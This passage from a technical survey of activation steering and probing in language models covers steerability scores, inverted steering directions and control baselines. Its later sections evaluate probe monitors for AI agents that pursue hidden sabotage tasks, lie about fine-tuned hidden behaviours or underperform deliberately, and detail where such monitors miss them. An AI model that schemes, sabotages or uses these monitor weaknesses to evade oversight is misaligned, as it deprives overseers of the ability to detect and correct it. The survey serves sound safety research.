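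Billa tested 24 concept families, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. Across five models, a family's best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability under steering. For example, questions about continents scored about 0.7 and steered well, while questions about parity (odd or even) scored below 0.05 and steering had little effect on them.

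The information could be present even when the score was low. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could correct the hidden state so that the output step gave the right answer to more than 70% of prompts in each of five other families. The logit lens alone scored zero there, and adding the mean difference had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers. A probe that finds a concept at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the mean difference will steer there.

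The high correlations depend on the choice of concepts. Across the five other families, which differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was weak and not significant (ρ = 0.18). The method also needs a single correct token, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have. In a small Llama model, steering toward refusal did work at the middle layer, where the two classes were well separated.

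### Choosing a layer without steering at all of them

After choosing a behaviour, a developer still has to choose a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether d′ could guide that choice, using five behaviours in three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters. A full search of 22 layers at five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and testing the three highest-ranked layers and keeping the best took 15. The table shows the median share of the improvement from the full search's best layer that each shortcut recovered.

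| Test and source of the hidden states | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer token | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The layer with the highest d′ sometimes did much worse than the best layer, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, with hidden states from just before the response, it scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as a fixed middle layer or three layers chosen at random. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was much the same across many datasets, so a fixed layer might do well too. Since d′ requires no additional runs of the model, trying the three layers with the highest d′ is still a reasonable start.

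Hundia and colleagues also tested whether they could use the geometry to tell which individual outputs steering had changed successfully. They ran the model again on each steered answer, this time without steering, and checked which side of the midpoint between the class averages the hidden state fell on. In multiple choice, this check matched the actual answer almost perfectly for the three behaviours with d′ of roughly 5 to 10, but did little better than chance for the two with d′ of about 1.7 to 2.5. In open-ended text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours and models.

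Steering could still work when d′ was low. Survival instinct was one of the two behaviours with low separation, but steering raised the share of matching answers in Llama from 46% to 78%.

### Steering with autoencoder features

When the steering vector is a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, there are no labelled pairs for computing SNR or d′. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used the autoencoder's weights instead. For each feature, it measured the average cosine similarity between the feature's output direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. It then found the smallest push along the feature that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

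Features with closer neighbours generally needed a smaller push. The rank correlation was −0.55 among 73 features in Gemma 2 9B, but only −0.19 to −0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, it was near zero among features that responded. The scores could rank features in some models, but they explained almost none of the variance in the size of the push.

One likely reason is that a push along one feature also moves the hidden state along its neighbours. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. Crowding may therefore help only when the neighbours serve the same behaviour. It might also increase side effects, a question Khan and colleagues left for later work. Lim and Dasari, discussed in the section on feature selection, found that features with more neighbours were also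 more likely to reappear when the autoencoder was retrained. A feature's reproducibility and its response to steering may thus have a common cause, but the only evidence linking crowding to steering comes from refusal.

### From answer logits to written text

Measuring steerability as a slope fitted to two answer logits assumes that stronger steering keeps producing more of the behaviour. Steering too strongly makes generated text incoherent, which the slope can miss.

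In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, expressed it coherently, or failed to answer the prompt coherently. As the steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of useful strengths was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others.

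Overall success rates were 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include attempts at steering strengths that were too weak or too strong, so more than 23% of the concepts may have been steerable. Noisy vectors may also have caused some failures, since each vector came from only 50 positive and 50 negative examples. At a true SNR of 0.02, two mean differences computed from that many examples would have an agreement of only 0.50.

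Fan and colleagues could predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a steered response. They compared the hidden states with and without steering at four positions within the first six tokens and at several layers, and trained a classifier to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. On concepts it had not been trained on, the classifier had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Unlike SNR or d′, this method requires starting to steer, but it avoids generating and judging every full response.

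### Deciding what to change

The studies of SNR and d′ tested mean-difference vectors almost exclusively, so their scores may not carry over to other steering methods. The evidence is also correlational. No experiment has raised a concept's separation while holding everything else fixed and then checked whether steering improved.

The scores still help the developer decide what to try next. If the corrected SNR is above zero but independent samples would agree poorly, the developer needs more texts. If agreement is high but SNR is low, more texts of the same kind are unlikely to help much. The developer could instead try a layer with better separation, or divide the dataset into narrower behaviours and compute the directional agreement within each. Comparing the wrong-way fraction for each answer letter would show whether the format is the cause. If both agreement and SNR are high, the vector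 is a good candidate for a steering test. The test is still necessary because a direction that separates the classes well can steer backwards.

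## Testing whether a reproducible direction steers as intended

A direction can be reproducible and classify held-out texts well but still do little when a developer adds it to the hidden state, so the only way to find out what it does is to run the model with it. The separation scores in the previous section help narrow down the candidates, but they may not predict how well a direction steers the generated text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the distance separating the two classes and how strongly the steered responses showed the behaviour. This is weak evidence against SNR or d′, because the study did not divide the distance by the within-class spread. It also used the final score instead of the change from the unsteered model, even though behaviours probably differ in how common they are without steering.

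### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

To compare directions at an equal side effect, Sadeghi and Becker take a set of neutral sentences and compute the model's next-token probabilities after each one, without steering (p₀) and with steering (p₁). The side effect K is the average over sentences of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p₀(t) log(p₀(t)/p₁(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. K is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged.

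For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, while the effect on behaviour grows roughly in proportion to it. Suppose direction A raises the intended answer's score by 0.5 with a K of 0.004, and direction B raises it by 0.4 with a K of 0.001. Halving A's strength reduces its K to 0.001 and its effect to about 0.25, so B is clearly better at an equal side effect.

Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths, measured K on 200 Wikipedia sentences, and interpolated to estimate each direction's effect at a fixed K budget. They set the budget for each model and concept to the K produced by steering along the mean difference with a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state (a hundredth in Gemma, whose hidden states are much longer). For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the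 change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after a review excerpt and the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

### Where probing and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions from the w_λ family described earlier, in which a small λ corrects strongly for within-class variation and a large λ gives nearly the mean difference. They tried 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and the mean difference itself, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows which values were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The "matched" column comes from a second experiment, described below, in which the probe and the steering used the same kind of text.

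| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

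In all six combinations, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best. For truthfulness, the best probes steered weakly (see the first section). Gemma's mean difference barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60), but it steered truthfulness about as strongly as Qwen's mean difference did.

A calculation accounts for most of the weakness of the truthfulness probes. If the model's answers respond only to the part of a push along the mean difference, a direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference is the cosine similarity between the two, multiplied by how much harder the direction can push within the budget. Across both concepts, the directions at λ = τ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. For truthfulness, this predicts 33% to 38% of the mean difference's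 effect. The prediction was somewhat too high for Llama and Qwen and too low for Gemma, whose mean difference contains a large component that does not steer.

The result does not depend much on the layer or the budget. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers with a coarser set of λ values, and directions closer to the mean difference again steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered. At the main layer, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond for budgets from a quarter to four times the original.

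The layer comparison also shows that a probe can perform well at a layer where steering has little effect. At layer 10 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946, and steering with the mean difference raised the log-likelihood gap by 0.455. At layer 28, the best probe's AUROC was almost the same (0.937), but steering with the mean difference raised the gap by only 0.011. Similarly, the general truth direction in the study by Ying and colleagues transferred well as a monitor but steered poorly.

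### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best probe roughly matched the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on one set of reviews and tested it on another. On the second set, the chosen direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

Much of this depended on the texts used to compute the directions. The probe's input was the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The shorter texts also lowered the probes' AUROC slightly, so matching the texts may not explain the whole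 change.

With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ unexpectedly beat the mean difference by 30% for truthfulness in Gemma, mostly because the mean difference had become weaker. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The steering optimum still lay closer to the mean difference than the probing optimum did.

A developer should therefore compute the direction from texts that resemble the prompts it will steer, starting with the mean difference. Values of λ between 10τ and 100τ are also worth trying, as long as the developer confirms any gain on a separate set of prompts.

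### Directions that steer backwards

A direction can also have a strong and consistent effect with the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) studied the outputs of single attention heads, which the model adds to the hidden state. In some heads, the mean difference detected a concept well but suppressed it when added. For example, one head in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's average wealth-seeking score fell steadily as steering toward the concept grew stronger.

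An air conditioner shows the same mismatch between detection and control. It runs hardest on hot days, so its power use is a good sign of heat, but turning it up cools the room. A head might likewise become active when a concept is present and push the output away from that concept, although Torop and colleagues do not establish that this is the cause.

Comparing split halves would not reveal the problem, because both halves would give the same backward direction. Unlike the wrong-way inputs in the previous section, a backward direction affects the average, so reversing its sign corrects the problem.

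Torop and colleagues looked in three models for inverted directions for each of five concepts: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each concept in each model, they used validation questions to select the three strongest inverted heads and the three strongest normal ones, then measured all 90 on new questions. The results show that inverted heads occur across models and concepts, but not how common they are, because the search kept only the strongest.

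Finding the sign of each head by generating and judging text would be slow, so they developed a test based on the model's later heads:

1. Give the model questions without answers, and add the head's direction at several strengths α, both positive and negative.
2. In each later head that detects the concept well, measure how much the score along that head's own mean difference changes, and divide by the score's standard deviation across questions.
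3. Find the slope of this change against α.
4. Average the slopes over the later heads, and reverse the direction if the average is negative.

If an α of 10 lowers a later head's score by 0.3 standard deviations and an α of −10 raises it by 0.3, the slope is −0.03. Pushing toward the concept in the first head therefore makes the later head's output look as if the concept were absent.

The average slope separated inverted from normal heads with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% of them correctly. For corrigibility in Gemma 3 12B, the measurement took 3 seconds per steering strength, compared with almost 3 minutes to generate the text.

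Torop and colleagues then applied the test to Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers the heads with the highest AUROC, all with the same sign. They reversed the sign for heads with negative slopes and had a language model judge the written answers. This improved on ordinary ITI in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The experiments covered both promoting and suppressing each concept, and the three that showed no improvement were all in Qwen.

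The improvement suggests that ITI had been pushing some heads the wrong way. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen heads would be a useful further control. The 81% accuracy was measured on heads with strong effects, and the test may be less accurate for heads with weaker effects. A developer can use the test to choose a starting sign, but should still check how the model behaves with each sign.

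### Why the probe's own score is circular

It might seem natural to check steering with the probe that supplied the direction. For a logistic probe with weights w, adding α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ raises the probe's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) by exactly α‖w‖. To move the logit from g to a target g*, a developer therefore needs

α = (g* − g)/‖w‖

Gao and colleagues used this rule with RAPTOR, which is why its probe-based success rate was 100%. Their target probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a logit of about 9.2. If a hidden state's logit starts at −2 and ‖w‖ is 1.5, an α of about 7.5 reaches the target.

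A probe trained on random labels would succeed just as often, because the calculation uses only the probe and the hidden state it reads, not the model's later layers. The rule can also require very large pushes. The median α was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the concept and direction, but the largest was 249.

The separate sentiment test by Gao and colleagues used 100 neutral film prompts, each run with three random seeds. A language model rated the responses without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the intended sentiment was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with the Gaussian Concept Subspace and 2.88 with RAPTOR. RAPTOR did change the text, but much less than the 100% success rate suggests.

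These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method gave valid responses. If steering made some responses invalid, excluding those cases hides some of the damage it did. Torop and colleagues handled this better by giving broken responses the worst possible score (the lowest when promoting a concept, the highest when suppressing it), so damaging the model could never count as success.

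Testing with a probe at a later layer is less circular, because the steering change has to pass through part of the model before reaching it. In the test for inverted directions, the later heads' readings often moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, which cannot happen with the probe that supplied the direction. But a later probe still measures hidden states, and the developer needs to know how steering affects the model's answers.

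### Choosing the control directions

Steering in any direction can change an answer that the model was unsure of. Using PopQA, a set of factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker computed the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. They then steered in this "unknown" direction and compared the result with steering in a random direction at an equal level of side effects.

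Among wrong answers that the model had rarely repeated, steering with the "unknown" direction increased replies such as "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The random direction increased them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. The "unknown" direction also corrected some wrong answers to questions the model had answered correctly on another attempt (11%, 3% and 3%), but the random direction corrected about as many (6%, 6% and 9%). Without that comparison, a developer might have concluded that the "unknown" direction helped the model recall facts.

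However, random directions are an easy standard to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task and compared them with other directions of equal length. The table gives the normalised effects.

| Direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three structured comparison directions | 0.085 or less | 0.612 to 0.665 |
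| Random direction | 0.085 or less | 0.175 |

In Qwen, the intended vector had three times the effect of the random direction, but all three structured directions had a larger effect than the intended one. A random control alone would have made the vector look specific. The study also changed which output label stood for which answer while keeping the task the same. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that the vector pushed the models toward particular outputs instead of changing the task they performed.

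A direction computed from shuffled labels is a useful intermediate control. Like the sampling error in the real direction, it tends to lie along the axes where the texts vary most, because it is a difference between two averages of real texts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in a comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma models.

They also compared steering with prompting, the most important baseline for a developer who only wants the behaviour. Any activation steering method that expressed the intended concepts more strongly than prompts written for them also caused greater side effects. Steering may still be worthwhile when a developer needs to adjust the strength of the behaviour continuously, but outperforming a random direction doesn't show that steering is the best tool.

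### Freezing the vector before the final test

A developer who tries several layers, signs and strengths will probably pick a combination that did well partly by luck. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, separated selection from testing for seven behaviours in four models. For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer using validation questions, then chose the strength in each direction that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then froze the vector and tested it on new questions.

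The vectors ranked similarly by their effect on behaviour in the validation and test results, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The capability limits were harder to meet. A vector passed the final test if its effect was reliably above zero and, for every benchmark, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy showed a loss no larger than the limit. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of the vectors passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

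Some vectors may have failed the 1-point budget because the benchmarks were too small. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses expected. The true change in accuracy is then zero, but the measured change has a standard error of √(0.05/1,500), or about 0.58 points. The lower end of the interval is about 1.1 points below the measured change, so a harmless vector would fail more often than not. A developer who sets a strict budget needs enough questions to measure such small changes in accuracy.

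Raj also found that vectors within the budget could still harm capabilities outside the three benchmarks, and that effects on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free-form text. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to other languages in their comparison, the effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to grow, with less fluent and less relevant answers. Sadeghi and Becker's K covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so it would miss such changes. A developer also needs to measure quality on the intended prompts.

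### Carrying estimation error into the reported effect

Resampling the test prompts shows how much a vector's effect would vary on new prompts, but not how much it would vary if the vector were recomputed from new training texts. Most steering studies leave this second kind of variation out of their intervals. Yang and colleagues measure it separately by rerunning each method on training subsets of equal size and recording how much the improvement from steering varies.

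Split halves offer a way to include it. The developer computes a direction from each half of the training texts, steers with both on the same test prompts, and records the average effects S₁ and S₂. For a mean difference at its original length, the full-data direction is the average of the two half-data directions. If the model responds roughly linearly, its effect is also the average of S₁ and S₂, and the variance that comes from the training texts is about

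(S₁ − S₂)²/4

averaged over many random splits.

Suppose the full-data direction raises the intended answer's score by 0.70, with a standard error of 0.05 from resampling the prompts. If the effects of the directions from the two halves of the training texts typically differ by 0.40, the choice of training texts contributes a standard error of 0.20. The combined standard error is √(0.05² + 0.20²), or about 0.21.

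| Source of variation included | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| Test prompts only | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Test prompts and training texts | 0.30 to 1.10 |

Adding more test prompts would barely narrow the second interval. Only more training texts, or an estimator with less noise, would help.

Which interval to report depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy this exact vector needs the first interval. A researcher who claims that the estimator finds a direction that controls the concept needs the second, because another team would estimate the direction from different texts. If the claim also covers different wordings, the two halves should use different templates, as in the earlier section on resampling.

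Comparing how strongly the half-data and full-data directions steer can also show whether more training data would help. If every direction has the same length and only the part along the true direction affects the behaviour on average, the effect is proportional to the cosine with the true direction. That cosine is 1/√(1 + r) for the full data and 1/√(1 + 2r) for each half, where r is the noise ratio from the section on split halves. When r is 1, the halves steer about 18% less strongly than the full-data direction, and a direction trained on unlimited data would steer about 41% more strongly than it. If the halves steer just as strongly as the full-data direction, more texts of the same kind are unlikely to strengthen the steering.

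### The full steering test

1. Divide the prompts into validation and test sets, keeping different versions of the same question together. Use only the validation set to choose the layer, the estimator and the strength.
2. Set a side-effect budget before looking at the effects. Measure K on at least 200 neutral sentences, and check fluency and accuracy on prompts like those the model will receive.
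3. Steer at about six strengths in each direction, and interpolate the effect at the budget. If S(α) is the effect at strength α, then (S(α) − S(−α))/2 is the part that depends on the sign. If pushes in both directions change the behaviour in the same way, general disruption is the likely cause.
4. Repeat this at the same side effect with at least 19 random directions, several directions from shuffled labels, and one or two directions for related concepts. Include a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.
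5. Freeze the vector and its strength, then run the test prompts.
6. Report the average effect and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, separately for each answer format. When the model samples its text at random, run the unsteered model twice, because some scores will fall by chance even without steering.
7. Have a judge who doesn't know which responses were steered score the free-form text, and count broken responses as failures.
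8. Compute an interval by resampling the test prompts at least 1,000 times, again keeping versions of the same question together.
9. Refit the direction on both halves of at least 20 random splits of the training data, steer with each refit at the same side effect, and add the resulting variance to the interval.

The refits take the most compute of any step, since 20 splits produce 40 directions. Scoring multiple-choice answers takes one pass through the model per prompt, so a developer can run multiple-choice tests on all the refits and generate free-form text for only a few. Those few should include the refits with the weakest multiple-choice effects, since they are the most likely to fail in free-form text.

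## Testing whether a direction is fit for monitoring

A monitor's developer mainly needs to know how often its alarms are correct. AUROC on held-out texts only partly measures this, because it combines all thresholds into one number and doesn't depend on how common the concept is. A deployed monitor runs at a single threshold that the developer must fix in advance. Most of its inputs are harmless, so it needs a very low false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). Many inputs will also look unlike anything in the training set.

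### Why most alarms are false when the concept is rare

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests are harmful, or about 1 in 12.

In general, let p be the share of texts that have the concept, R the recall (the share of those texts that the monitor flags) and F the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

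pR/(pR + (1 − p)F)

The table shows this share for a recall of 90%.

| Harmful requests | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Better recall barely increases the share of alarms that are real. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate F is 1%, catching every harmful request would raise that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

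Measuring such low rates takes many harmless texts. With n independent texts, the standard error of F is √(F(1 − F)/n). For the standard error to be a tenth of F, a developer needs about 10,000 texts when F is 1% and about 100,000 when F is 0.1%.

### From AUROC to recall at a low false-positive rate

If both classes have Gaussian scores with the same spread, and their averages are s standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as in an earlier section. A threshold that flags 1% of the texts without the concept lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so the recall is

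Φ(s − 2.33)

An AUROC of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a recall of only 50%, and an AUROC of 0.99 to a recall of 83%.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report both measures for probes that detect false statements. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript. Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

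Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage. In half of the runs, the system prompt gave the agent a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account while repaying the user's friends. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the step by subtracting the probe's score for the answer "Yes" from its score for "No". They counted every step from the start of the side task as positive.

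The next table shows the results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The "expected" column uses the Gaussian formula.

| Probe | AUROC | Expected recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, averaged over six layers | 0.89 | 28% | 16% |
| Small neural networks, averaged over six layers | 0.94 | 45% | 31% |
| Axial probe (a small transformer over tokens and layers) | 0.98 | 72% | 61% |
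| EFC probe (means and covariances over tokens, with layers combined) | 0.98 | 72% | 65% |

The linear probes lost the most recall, and the two best probes are not single directions. This ranking doesn't hold for every model. In Nemotron-3 Ultra, the averaged linear probes had 46% recall and the EFC probe had 29%.

Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ greatly at a low false-positive rate. On BashArena, a second sabotage benchmark built on system-administration tasks, the EFC probe had an AUROC of 0.980 with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent. Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agent's actions as text, had 0.976. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 73% of the positive steps and Haiku caught 35%.

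For the largest model in each of the three families tested, the best probe caught more steps than two text monitors (Kimi K3 and the agent's own model reading its transcript). But the comparison favours the probes, because the hidden states came from runs whose system prompt described the side task, and the text monitors did not see that prompt. A probe would lack this advantage if the agent had acquired its hidden aim in training.

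Recall per step also doesn't measure how many sabotaged runs a monitor would catch, since a single alarm may be enough to catch one. Similarly, a single false alarm may be enough to flag an honest run. Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged about 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 54% of runs that long would be flagged at least once. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in deployment.

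### Where the threshold comes from

Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the harmless steps of the same test runs, so the 1% rate was guaranteed. A deployed monitor needs a threshold set on earlier data.

One test used multiple-choice questions where a hint had led the model to abandon its original answer. Thresholds were set to flag 5% of honest transcripts like those in the training set. In the larger models, the axial probe then flagged 53% to 97% of the false replies about the hint and at most 7% of the honest ones. In the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of the honest replies. How well a threshold carries over can therefore vary widely between models.

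A small error in setting the threshold can also inflate a probe's measured recall. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated a deception probe with a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the recall was 73.2%.

### Lies that a model learned in training

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors built on prompted lies would work on lies a model had learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour. One, for instance, assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour, which was some evidence that the denials were lies.

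Three detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained-in lies (chance is 0.50). A language model that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the behaviour.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these fine-tuned models, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from Cooney and colleagues. The two groups used different training data, different probe designs and different honest answers as the comparison set. Single-layer linear probes trained on the newer data had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers, so the probe design seems to account for roughly half of the gap or more.

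These results still fall short of a reliable monitor. In a version of the test that hid the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight models. At a false-positive rate of 2%, its recall ranged from 5% to 94%, with a median of 40%. A simple baseline that compared the model's own probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the same question did almost as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39%.

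### Carrying a probe to a successor model

Developers often replace a model within months, and retraining a probe each time takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after such a change. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

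The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos measured how far the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts rotated from each base model to its successors, and how much the transferred probe's AUROC changed.

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate test set built from OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

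Rotation alone should cause some loss. If both classes were round Gaussian clouds, a probe rotated by an angle θ from the new direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation s. For the reasoning models, this predicts that the transferred probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may lie along axes the probe gives no weight, where it can't affect the score.

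AUROC also makes such losses look small. Suppose a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.93, and the old probe is 35 degrees away from it and keeps only the predicted 82% of the separation. The old probe's AUROC would be 0.89, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be 27% instead of 41%. A developer therefore needs to check recall at the intended threshold as well as AUROC.

The thresholds were much less reliable than the AUROC. On the base models, the default threshold of 0.5 predicted probability flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. With the model and probe unchanged, a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

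AUROC can't detect a shift that affects every score equally. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold flags 1% of them. If a model update adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%.

Change in direction and loss of performance are therefore separate quantities. A rotation of up to 35 degrees lowered AUROC on XSTest by at most 0.011. Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24 for the base models' probes, without any rotation.

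The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier was also smaller on the new test set. The classifier, trained on the frequencies of short character sequences, had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench, it had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes, and the advantage was only 0.03 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe.

### Choosing a subspace for unfamiliar data

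Probes may transfer poorly because they rely on features specific to the training set. If so, removing those features before training should help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and evaluated them on three other datasets, including one in which the model concealed insider trading in a report and one in which it deliberately underperformed.

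They computed the first 100 principal components of the training hidden states, then searched for a small set of components that would help a probe transfer:

1. Start with no components.
2. Add each remaining component in turn, train a probe on the role-play data using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on some of the target data.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.
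5. Test the final probe on target data that the search did not use.

The search selected 8 to 15 components on average. It needs target labels, so it shows only what a good choice of components could achieve. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data. A language model read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs.

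| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading report | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe didn't help on any of the datasets, which suggests the probe relied most on features that did not transfer.

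The report result is promising, but the underperformance result is still too weak for a monitor. The study used one model and one training dataset and did not test a fixed threshold. A developer could use this method to pick candidate probes, then compare them on data from a source that wasn't used to pick them.

More varied training data might also help, but counting datasets is not a reliable way to measure variety. When Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of training transcripts at 39,000, using all 28 data families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Many of these families share the same follow-up format, which may be why adding more made so little difference.

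### What a production monitor required

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows that a deployed probe has to handle many kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the monitors that Google deployed in Gemini.

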